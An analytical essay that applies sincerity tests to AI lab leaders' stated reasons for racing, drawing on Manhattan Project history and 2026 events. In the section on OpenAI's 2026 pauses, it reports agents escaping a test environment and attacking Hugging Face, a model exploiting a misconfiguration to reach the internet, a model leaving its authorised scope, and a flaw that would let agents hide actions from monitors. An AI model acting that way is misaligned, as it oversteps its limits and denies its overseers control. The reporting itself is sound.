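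Amodei told Bloomberg that Anthropic's commercial lead lets it be more careful, and that this is very hard for a company that is not ahead. If that is a lab's reason for wanting to lead, its caution should grow as its lead grows. The lead that matters is technical, because revenue does not show how long a careless rival would need to build the same system. A lab that is six months ahead could spend four of those months on extra testing and still be ahead. A lab that doesn't may honestly be saving the time for a more dangerous model, but that explanation becomes harder to believe if the models keep getting more dangerous and the lab never uses any of it.

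What the lab delays also matters. If it keeps a model from customers but uses it to build the next one, it has reduced the danger of misuse without slowing the race.

A company that names its stopping conditions early gives up some of its freedom to reinterpret them. Most such conditions cover only the risk from the company's own systems. A leader who builds because of his rivals should also have a condition about rivals, such as slowing for a year whenever no less careful developer is within twelve months of his company. When a company changes a condition, the timing helps to show why. Loosening a limit weeks before the next model would cross it looks bad. A company that revises its limits when no model is near them, and tightens some while loosening others, can more credibly say it has learned something.

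The test about the less careful rival goes most directly to the stated reason. Take the lab that lowered the total risk by a quarter of a point, with a one-in-four share and a 20 percent risk from its own system. Now let the rivals improve by themselves, so that their risk falls from 30 percent to 25, while hurry still adds 4 points and copying still removes 1. If the lab builds, the total risk is

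$$0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times (25\% + 4\% - 1\%) = 26\%,$$

while if it stays out, the risk is 25 percent. The world is safer than before, but the lab now makes it slightly more dangerous.

A leader who sincerely builds AI because rivals are less careful should therefore be pleased when a rival catches up on safety, and should then ask whether he still needs to compete. This is awkward for a leader who wants to start a race to the top on safety. As the race succeeds, rivals become more nearly as careful as his lab, and the case for building depends more on the claim that they would drop their new safeguards if his lab left. That may be true, but he has to argue for it.

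A lab that wanted to know whether it had sped up the race could record when rivals brought forward launches, raised money or changed their research plans after its releases. It could hire an outsider to judge how much of this would have happened anyway. The answer would be rough, but a leader could still say beforehand how many months of lost time would make him think that founding the company had been a mistake. A leader who collects examples of rivals copying his safeguards, but never of rivals hurrying because of him, is measuring only the influence that reflects well on him.

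### Leaders who also want the benefits

The tests are simplest for a leader who cares only about preventing catastrophe. Most AI leaders also want the benefits of AI, and they can consistently refuse a joint stop to get them. If the stop would cut the risk of catastrophe from 25 percent to 1 percent, a leader who thinks the benefits justify 30 percentage points of risk should, by his own values, refuse it.

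A leader who would rather keep building than accept a joint stop can't say that a less careful rival is his whole reason for building, because the rival would have to stop too. He has another reason, and the public needs to hear it. If he thinks the benefits are worth the danger, he is asking people to accept a danger they could avoid, not one they would face anyway because someone worse would build it.

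This makes refusing a joint stop weaker evidence of pretence than it first appears. Suppose that 40 percent of sincere believers would accept a real offer, while the rest would refuse because they want the benefits too much, and that 10 percent of pretenders would accept. Accepting is then strong evidence of sincerity, because believers are four times as likely as pretenders to do it. But 60 percent of believers would refuse, compared with 90 percent of pretenders, so a refusal would lower an observer's estimate of the chance that a leader is sincere only from 50 percent to 40 percent.

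An interviewer can learn more by asking a leader how many years of delay he would accept to bring the risk from 25 percent down to 10 than by asking whether he would accept a joint stop at all. A joint stop postpones the benefits and need not cancel them, so a leader who believes his own risk estimate, and wants both the cures and a future in which to enjoy them, would normally accept some delay. If he would not accept even one year, he must think that a year's benefits are worth 15 percentage points of risk, or that the delay would not make anyone safer. Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and an interviewer can set aside the first objection by asking him to imagine inspections that work.

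It is hard to tell whether someone builds AI for all the reasons they give. The best chance to find out comes when one of those reasons disappears and the others remain.

### When Germany dropped out of the race for the atomic bomb

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, for a reason much like the replacement premise. They feared that Germany would build the bomb first if the Allies held back, but it later became clear that Germany would not.

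The fear seems to have been real. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about German work and assumed that German physicists knew what he knew. The warning also strengthened his case for speeding up his own programme, so he had a reason to give it whether or not he believed it. At about that time, the Germans were concluding that a bomb would take more effort than they could spare.

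The Allies learned this gradually. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German project was going nowhere. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not treat the matter as settled while real possibilities remained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that America was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race to them in the past tense.

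In November 1944, eight months before the first American atomic test, an Allied scientific mission searched captured laboratories and papers in Strasbourg. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reproduces a passage that the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, wrote years later, calling the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. At the time Goudsmit was less certain, and Groves did not fully accept the conclusion until the spring of 1945.

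Groves's caution was reasonable for a while. Someone who thinks a Nazi bomb would be a catastrophe can consistently keep building even if he puts the chance of one at only 5 percent. After Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, the chance was zero. But Frank Oppenheimer, a physicist at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, and the brother of its director, Robert Oppenheimer, recalled in the documentary *Day After Trinity* that nobody slowed down. He said the machinery had caught them in its trap. According to the film, the scientists there had begun working six-day weeks shortly after American intelligence learned that the German effort had failed.

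### The physicist who left

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, did leave. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, recorded in 1989, he told the historian Martin Sherwin that fear of a German bomb was the only reason he ever worked on one. He had agonised for months in 1939 over whether to do so. His old professor in Poland declined to advise him, but said he would not do such work himself. Germany's conquest of Poland that September convinced Rotblat to go ahead.

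At Los Alamos, Rotblat saw how much money and labour the bomb required of a rich country whose factories nobody was bombing, and he began to doubt that Germany could match it. He stayed even after a dinner in March 1944 at which, as he recalled in *Rotblat Account*, Groves appalled him by remarking that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

That autumn James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told Rotblat that the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat remembered the conversation being in October, while the Department of Energy's *Joseph Rotblat* puts it in November. He asked to leave soon afterwards and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. He later told a writer for The New York Review of Books that he decided to leave because of the news about Germany, not because of Groves's remark.

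The timing of his departure is good evidence that his stated reason was sincere. He had stayed for months after something else upset him, but he left quickly once the fact his reason depended on changed. Leaving also caused him trouble, because security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb, and he had to refute it.

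Even this case has confounders. *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)* (2012), by the nuclear weapons historian Alex Wellerstein, reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, thinks the British pushed Rotblat out. Groves was quarrelling with them over French scientists on the project who wanted to return to Paris, and Chadwick could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British. Rotblat had refused to change his nationality, and his wife was trapped in Poland. He acknowledged that he had left personal matters out of his story and that they were not unimportant.

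If Brown is right, Rotblat might have gone home whatever he thought about Germany. But Wellerstein dates the quarrel over the French scientists to December 1944, and by Rotblat's account he had already asked to leave. The quarrel may therefore better explain why the British let him go than why he asked.

### Why the others stayed

Security officers forbade Rotblat to discuss his departure, so he gathered his colleagues' reasons for staying from conversations before he left and long afterwards. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. These physicists thought any debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others expected the bomb to save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped when the German danger passed, but feared that a protest would damage their careers. He thought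 all these people, who at least had a social conscience, were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

Robert Wilson, who led the research division at Los Alamos and had been a pacifist before the war, gave a similar account of himself. He said in *Day After Trinity* that he would like to think he would have walked away when Germany lost, and could not understand why he had not. The idea "simply was not in the air", and he knew of nobody who had suggested it or left. Rotblat had left the same laboratory more than four months before the surrender. But he had agreed to tell people he was worried about his wife, so his colleagues were not told the real reason for the one departure that might have made them consider leaving too.

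Wilson did make people discuss the question. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he described calling a meeting in early 1945 about why they were still building a bomb when the war in Europe was nearly won. Robert Oppenheimer warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble, then came and dominated the discussion. The scientists settled on a new reason to continue. They thought the founders of the United Nations should know that atomic bombs existed, so it would be best to demonstrate one before the organization was founded. That gave them a deadline, but they kept working after it passed. The founding conference opened on 25 April, the delegates signed the charter on 26 June, and the first test took place on 16 July.

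This does not show that the fear of Germany had been a pretext. Nearly everyone stayed, including people who had joined out of real fear, so staying barely distinguishes them from people who had never cared about Germany. If 99 percent of the frightened and all of the indifferent stayed, the likelihood ratio would be 0.99. Many of the scientists also did not know what Rotblat knew, because Groves had reason to keep the news from them.

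After Germany surrendered on 8 May 1945, fear of a German bomb could not have been why anyone was still working, so those who continued had some other sufficient reason. A scientist who wanted to end the war with Japan was consistent, although his reason no longer had anything to do with a rival's bomb. In the same way, if a lab kept its pace after its careless rival collapsed, observers could conclude that its leader had other sufficient reasons, but not that he had lied about the rival. They should then check whether he had mentioned those reasons before the collapse.

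A chief executive's failure to slow down would be stronger evidence about what he believes than a physicist's failure to resign was about what the physicist believed. Rotblat's departure could not have stopped the bomb, and a junior scientist who stayed could reasonably think his choice made no difference. The head of a lab can slow the whole company down, and he knows far more about his rivals than the physicists at Los Alamos knew about Germany.

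The kind of momentum Wilson described is also a reason to write down stopping conditions early. Rotblat could see that his reason no longer applied partly because he had spent months in 1939 working out what it was. In *Remembering Joseph Rotblat born on this day in 1908*, an online tribute, contributors took this as a practical lesson, and one planned to list in advance the situations that would make him quit a project.

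### Szilard's petition

Leo Szilard, the physicist who first thought of a nuclear chain reaction, urged the United States to work on the bomb because he feared Germany. He stayed on the project after Germany's defeat, but tried to change how the government would use the bomb. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, dated 17 July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues at the Chicago laboratory wrote that they had feared an atomic attack on America until recently, and that Germany's defeat had averted this danger. They asked the President not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published the terms of surrender in detail and Japan had refused them. They argued that America's lead in atomic power brought with it "the obligation of restraint".

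An earlier version of Szilard's petition, printed in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, went further and asked that the United States not use atomic bombs at all in that phase of the war. It collected 59 signatures in Chicago, but Szilard rewrote it to win wider support. He had sent the early version to colleagues at other sites with a cover letter dated 4 July 1945, in which he argued that people condemned ordinary Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and that scientists on the project would have much less excuse for silence.

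Neither the President nor Stimson saw the petition before the bombing of Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's introduction to the *Szilard Petition*. The petition may have harmed the people who signed it. Project records listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important" and often noted when they had left their jobs. Gene Dannen, who published the full text and the names, concludes that officials probably used these lists to retaliate.

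By the six tests, Szilard reacted when the feared rival fell and asked his own side to use its lead to exercise restraint, at some risk to himself. He did so ten weeks after Germany's surrender, and he asked for limits on using the bomb, not an end to the work. His conduct is good evidence that the German danger had mattered to him, but not that it was his only reason.

When Chang asked Amodei whether he saw parallels between himself and Oppenheimer, Amodei told Bloomberg that he identified most with Szilard. He called Oppenheimer a "failure case", because he thinks AI will go well only with checks and balances everywhere, not with larger-than-life figures at the centre. According to The Information, Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, in which Szilard is a central character, has become essential reading for Anthropic's employees.

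A leader who only pretends to fear AI catastrophe could admire Szilard as easily as one who believes in the danger, but Szilard's example does give an interviewer a good question. Szilard urged his country to race because of one rival, Germany, and asked for restraint once Germany had lost. An interviewer could ask Amodei which company or country is the equivalent rival for him, and how far behind it would have to fall before he slowed down. Amodei would not need to petition a president, because he could start by slowing his own company.

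## Applying the tests to OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind

### OpenAI's original reason

OpenAI began with an argument much like the one that led Szilard into atomic research, with Google in Germany's place. On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI that would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and added that they would obviously "comply with/aggressively support all regulation". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

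Altman states the replacement premise here but doesn't say why Google would be worse. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), the founders thought a nonprofit was the most trustworthy builder of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that broadly matches or exceeds people, and Google's lab belonged to a for-profit company. The care gap they had in mind came largely from ownership.

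That gap has narrowed. OpenAI set up a profit-making arm in 2019, and in October 2025 turned it into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit held about a quarter of the shares. OpenAI also scores only slightly higher than Google DeepMind on the Future of Life Institute's index. Altman can reply that xAI or DeepSeek is now the careless rival. That may be a good reason to keep building, but it differs from the one he gave Musk, and he would need to argue for it separately.

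### The promise to stop competing

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Someone who believed the 2015 argument ought to make a promise like this. If the likely winner is as careful as OpenAI, the care gap is zero, and staying in the race could only make the winner hurry. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, once expressed the same thought, saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, written to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, quotes him as evidence that building AGI is secondary to the company's charitable purpose.

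OpenAI has never said it was invoking the promise, although parts of its trigger now seem to have been met. Anthropic has the highest safety grade on the index. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its leaders openly talked about the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If they were even roughly right, every company within a few months of the leading lab had a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years.

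The remaining condition is "before we do". While OpenAI and Anthropic keep overtaking each other, neither is clearly going to be first, so OpenAI can say that the condition does not hold. The charter expresses fear of exactly this kind of close race, but its promise is hardest to trigger in one. OpenAI could still publish a yearly assessment of whether any rival qualifies and why. That would take little effort and give outsiders something to challenge.

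OpenAI came closest to invoking its charter in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, it approached Dario Amodei about running the company and merging it with Anthropic, Reuters reported at the time. Amodei declined, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Those directors had not publicly described the approach as a use of the charter.

OpenAI's inaction could have innocent explanations. Competition law might forbid two leading companies from joining forces, or the rival might not want the help. The charter also addresses the objection that OpenAI could do its good work without frontier models. It states OpenAI's belief that the company had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy on policy and safety alone would not be enough.

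### OpenAI and binding rules

Altman's 2015 promise to support all regulation did not last. In May 2023 he told the United States Senate that an agency should license the most powerful models. That month, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*, he, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for strong oversight of superintelligence but warned against applying similar standards to far less capable technology. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required safety plans for the most expensive models, and said the federal government should handle the matter. In 2025 Altman told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be "disastrous".

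By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, replied that technology companies have long said one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states, Axios reported. Bores is not neutral, since a political fund backed by Brockman had set out to defeat his campaign for Congress. But anyone can check the record to see whether a company lobbied against a bill.

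This record resembles the pretext in the second test, where a leader supports strict rules in general but opposes the bills that legislators write. It also fits a leader who sincerely thinks that fifty sets of state rules would be a mess. In 2025 OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in full, which counts in its favour. The most useful evidence now would be OpenAI's support for a drafted federal bill with an enforcement agency and penalties, given while the bill could still pass.

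### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month OpenAI paused frontier training work and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This time it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its defences, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*). The Press Trust of India dates the incident to 20 September, so the second pause lasted at most eleven days.

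OpenAI says the September pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That is probably true, but both pauses followed accidents, and a company that cared only about lawsuits and regulators would also pause after its agents had attacked somebody. If 95 percent of sincere leaders and 70 percent of pretenders would pause in that position, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.4. A pause that didn't follow an accident would be much stronger evidence of sincerity.

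OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it seemed. Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that earlier in September, OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because people were using Astra so heavily. Chips that are not training a model can serve paying customers. However, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI suspended even "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, which means running them as agents. Labs use agents to help build their next models, so OpenAI was slowing its own research as well as its product launches.

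In late September OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a flagship launch is expensive, and the model had not yet harmed any customers, so the decision is better evidence of concern than the pauses are. By late November, however, OpenAI had released Astra 6.2, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*. The new version's results on the tests its predecessor failed would help show whether the delay achieved anything.

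OpenAI also wrote a stopping condition into its safety rules before it needed one. It has pledged to pause development when a model reaches the "critical" risk level until it can build better controls, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. After the Hugging Face attack, several outside experts thought OpenAI might have crossed that line. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as critical for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model, with the full cyber abilities restricted to a small group. OpenAI can say that it kept the pledge, because it had paused some work and strengthened its controls in August, but it judged for itself whether the new controls were good enough.

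Outside inspection would make such judgements easier to trust. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study dangerous AI behaviour, carry out a pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this. Letting outsiders publish an embarrassing finding is better evidence of consistency than promising to let them in.

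### Whether OpenAI looked for the harm it did

OpenAI did something close to the sixth test before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. It asked expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the race, and they predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would each reduce the acceleration. OpenAI published this forecast in the GPT-4 system card, which describes the model's risks, and launched anyway. By then it had spent eight months on safety work and testing, but it did not say how much acceleration would have been too much.

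By then there was already evidence that OpenAI had hurried at least one rival. Google had kept its own chatbot from the public, but after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red". Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". If OpenAI was founded to keep Google from carelessly building advanced AI first, hurrying Google was a serious drawback of the plan.

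OpenAI has long argued that early releases make AI safer, because people get used to the technology and find its flaws while it is still weak. Someone who believes this could launch quickly out of caution. But this argument does not explain what happened to the team that OpenAI set up in 2023 to control superintelligence. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

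| Test | OpenAI's result | Innocent explanation for what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a joint stop | Partly passed: Altman raised a voluntary pause with rivals, and OpenAI proposed shared limits in November 2026 | Working out terms takes time, and companies cannot enforce them alone |
| Backing binding rules and verification | Mixed: outside reviewers and the EU code on one side, opposition to particular bills on the other | It prefers one national law |
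| Spending a lead on caution | Not clearly run: the pauses followed accidents | It has had no long lead since 2023 |
| Naming in advance what would make it stop | Passed on paper; critical-level pledge arguably kept, charter promise never invoked | Rivals are level with it, not ahead |
| Reacting to the less careful rival | Failed as regards Google, its original rival | Other careless rivals have appeared |
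| Tracking whether it sped up the race | Partly passed in 2023, when it published the forecasts but did not act on all of them | Early release may expose flaws sooner |

### Musk and xAI

Musk has given similar risk figures for years. In March 2024 he said he probably agreed with Hinton that the chance of AI ending humanity was about 10 or 20 percent. He also said the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one. In February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan the chance of annihilation was 20 percent.

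Musk registered X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. Thirteen days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk was among the best-known signatories. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors, and they asked governments to impose one if the labs would not agree. At xAI's launch that July, Musk said he would pause superintelligence if he could, but that this did not seem realistic, so xAI would build it, he hoped in a good way.

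Musk's actions are consistent. By his own account, he was in an assurance game and joined because the others would not stop. He did not break the terms of the letter either, because xAI could not have trained anything better than GPT-4 within six months. The model it released that November was closer to GPT-3.5.

Musk's signature on the pause letter is weak evidence of what he believes. A six-month halt at the leading labs would have barely slowed xAI and given it time to catch up, so a founder who cared only about winning would also have had good reason to sign. A promise that xAI would accept the same halt once it caught up would have been much better evidence.

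Musk's 2024 support for SB 1047 was stronger evidence of consistency. He said it was a tough call that would upset some people, but that California should probably pass the bill. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it. Musk was suing OpenAI and may have enjoyed the contrast, but the bill would have burdened xAI at least as much as its rivals.

xAI's record on care is the weakest part of his case. Musk argued in 2023 that an AI devoted to seeking the truth about the universe would want to keep humans, because they are an interesting part of it. If he is right, he could think xAI's systems safer than anyone's even though the company failed the index, whose experts mostly grade policies and disclosures. But this theory needs evidence, and tests that found a growing danger of losing control of xAI's Grok models point the other way.

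In July 2025 Musk presented Grok 4 as the smartest AI in the world. If it was, xAI had a lead it could have used for safety work. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized xAI for releasing the model without a safety report, and xAI published one in August. Its risk framework, also from August 2025, includes a limit that outsiders can check. xAI may release a model only if the model lies less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise holds to be true. The limit is loose and does not affect what rivals do.

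When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, Musk replied on X, "Dario is right", but did not commit xAI to anything. He named no conditions and did not offer, as Altman had, to match the embedded evaluators. He may have thought that the details could wait for governments, or that a company behind the leaders has nothing to slow down.

| Test | xAI's result | Innocent explanation for what is missing |
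|---|---|---|
| Accepting a joint stop | Passed in words in 2023 and 2026, at little cost | Nobody has offered xAI terms |
| Backing binding rules and verification | Passed on SB 1047; no embedded evaluators | It has fewer staff for this work than its rivals |
| Spending a lead on caution | Failed in July 2025, if Grok 4 was really ahead; otherwise never run | The lead was tiny or disputed |
| Naming in advance what would make it stop | Partly passed: one checkable limit, on release only | The science of setting limits is young |
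| Reacting to the less careful rival | Failed: OpenAI and Google now score far higher on safety than xAI | Musk measures care differently |
| Tracking whether it sped up the race | Never run | A latecomer may think its effect is small |

### Hassabis and the conditional stop

Hassabis and his co-founders started DeepMind in 2010, when hardly anyone thought AGI was near, and sold it to Google in 2014. He did not start it to beat a careless rival who was about to win, and he usually justifies building AI by what it could do for science and medicine, so the tests about rivals fit him less well. But DeepMind is one of the clearest cases of a lab's existence drawing a competitor into the race, because OpenAI's founders wanted to beat it.

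In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. They asked Hassabis to state publicly that his company would stop developing frontier models if the other major labs did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, and Sheremet after 16 days. Hassabis had not made the statement. A spokesperson said that safety was a priority and that the benefits of AI would outweigh its risks.

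Their request was the joint-stop test in its simplest form. It would have committed Google DeepMind to nothing unless all its main rivals agreed, and a leader who thought extinction a serious possibility would normally want them to agree. Four months later in Davos, Hassabis said "I think so" to a pause joined by every company and country. On a panel with Amodei at the same meeting, he said a somewhat slower pace would be better for society but would need coordination.

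His answer in Davos was less than the strikers had requested. He advocated a pause but did not promise to take part in one, and he made it conditional on every country agreeing, while the strikers' condition covered only the major labs. Nobody expects every country to agree soon, so he risked little by saying yes. But he answered without a prepared text and did not look for a fault in the idea. A leader who wanted to race regardless might have looked for one.

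A sincere Hassabis might have had good reasons to refuse the strikers. He runs one part of Google, and only its parent company's leadership could commit the whole firm. Lawyers might treat a promise to halt if competitors also halt as an illegal agreement among the companies, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI researcher, has said that coordinating a slowdown raises antitrust issues. A company that gave way to one hunger strike might also expect more of them. None of these reasons would have stopped Hassabis from saying, as his own opinion, that Google should join such a halt.

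In July 2026 he made a more concrete proposal, for a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote that other AI leaders had endorsed it, and thought that such a body could in effect slow the field. Google's models would have to pass too, so the proposal is better evidence of consistency than "I think so". How much better depends on whether the body could block a release, and on whether Google would keep supporting it after its own model failed.

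Google's record when it has been ahead is mixed. Before ChatGPT, it held back chatbots it could have released, partly because it worried about errors and offensive answers. It also had a search business to protect, which is enough to explain the delay without any fear of catastrophe. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which immediately topped several rankings, and it published the model's safety document about three weeks later. In the following months, dozens of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking a commitment it made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google denied this.

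| Test | Google DeepMind's result | Innocent explanation for what is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting a joint stop | Partly passed in Davos; the strikers' request went unmet | Hassabis cannot commit Google, and antitrust law may forbid a promise |
| Backing binding rules and verification | Partly passed with the standards body; Google opposed SB 1047 | That bill may have been poorly designed |
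| Spending a lead on caution | Possibly passed before 2022, failed with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its leads have since been short |
| Naming in advance what would make it stop | Partly passed: it names dangerous capabilities, but makes some precautions depend on rivals | Some precautions achieve little if only one lab adopts them |
| Reacting to the less careful rival | Never run: this is not his stated reason | Not needed |
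| Tracking whether it sped up the race | Never run | When DeepMind started, there was hardly a race to speed up |

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the main AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, they asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow that progress deliberately if necessary.

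The list had 1,134 names on the first day, 267 of them anonymous, according to the copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved by akrolsmir (2026). It soon passed 1,200. The names at the top include Amodei, several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but not Altman, Hassabis or Musk. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

The table gives the first-day counts. The shares of staff are rough because they come from a slightly later count, quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that took the number of employees from LinkedIn.

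| Company | Signatures on 28 July | Share of staff | Company's own position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Endorsed |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Endorsed |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | No official endorsement |
| Meta | 62 | Not given | No official endorsement; its chief executive criticised rivals' "doom" that day |
| xAI | Conspicuously missing, according to thezvi | Not given | No official endorsement |

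Signing is harder for employees at some of these companies than at others. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive, while Meta employees were signing on the day that Mark Zuckerberg complained to the New York Times that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Each of the 62 signatures from Meta is therefore stronger evidence of the signer's sincerity than each of the 533 from Anthropic.

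Endorsing the letter committed the companies to nothing and left the next step to the government, so a company that only pretended to be worried would have endorsed it almost as readily as one that was. Not taking part is slightly stronger evidence of what a company believes, for the same reason that a leader's silence about danger is more revealing than a warning. xAI's absence may have a mundane explanation, since SpaceX had bought the company earlier in the year, and thezvi wrote of "what is left of it".

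The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* collected the main objections. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies "could just stop". That would be a fair reply to people who thought a unilateral stop would make the world safer, but the signatories were asking for help with a joint stop. Christian Catalini, an economist, asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. His question is a reason to want an international agreement with inspections, which the signatories wanted governments to prepare. Other critics suspected the large labs of trying to keep out smaller competitors. Nobody can check that suspicion until the tools exist and it is clear whom they would burden.

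### What followed the letter

For six weeks little happened in public beyond OpenAI's own pause. In mid-August, Siegler noted that there was still no formal agreement to slow down. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes him as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established". Two days later the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, answered for the government, saying "We can't pause" because China would not.

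Altman then told his staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though he expected agreement to be difficult. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September, and within nine hours the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace. Altman wrote that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks, The Indian Express reported. The voluntary White House Accord followed at the end of the month.

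On 30 November, hours after Anthropic announced that it was delaying the training of its next flagship model, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which would loosen as safety methods improved. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold, starting with whether people can monitor what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman did not say what role the government would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, as UA.News pointed out in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

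They also wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every frontier lab should be willing to say the same. Altman's 2015 email assumed that AI would be built whatever he did. If that is still true, OpenAI could avoid responsibility by refusing, but the decision about human control would pass to whoever built superintelligence instead. The promise protects people only if the other labs make it too and someone can check that they keep it.

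To measure how close a model is to a threshold, OpenAI suggested perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next piece of text the probabilities $p_1, p_2, \ldots, p_N$, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. But perplexity also depends on how a lab splits the text. Suppose one lab's model gives the correct next word a probability of one in 16. If another lab's model splits that word into two pieces and gives each a probability of one in four, it gives the whole word the same one-in-16 chance, but its perplexity is 4 instead of 16. Pachocki has acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare.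 An agreement based on perplexity would need a common text, a common unit and someone outside the companies to run the test.

OpenAI has started to publish its perplexity figures over time, although they are commercially sensitive, and has called on its rivals to do the same. On 30 November, four months after the letter, it said it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. The labs were still releasing new models at that point.

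## Applying the tests to Anthropic
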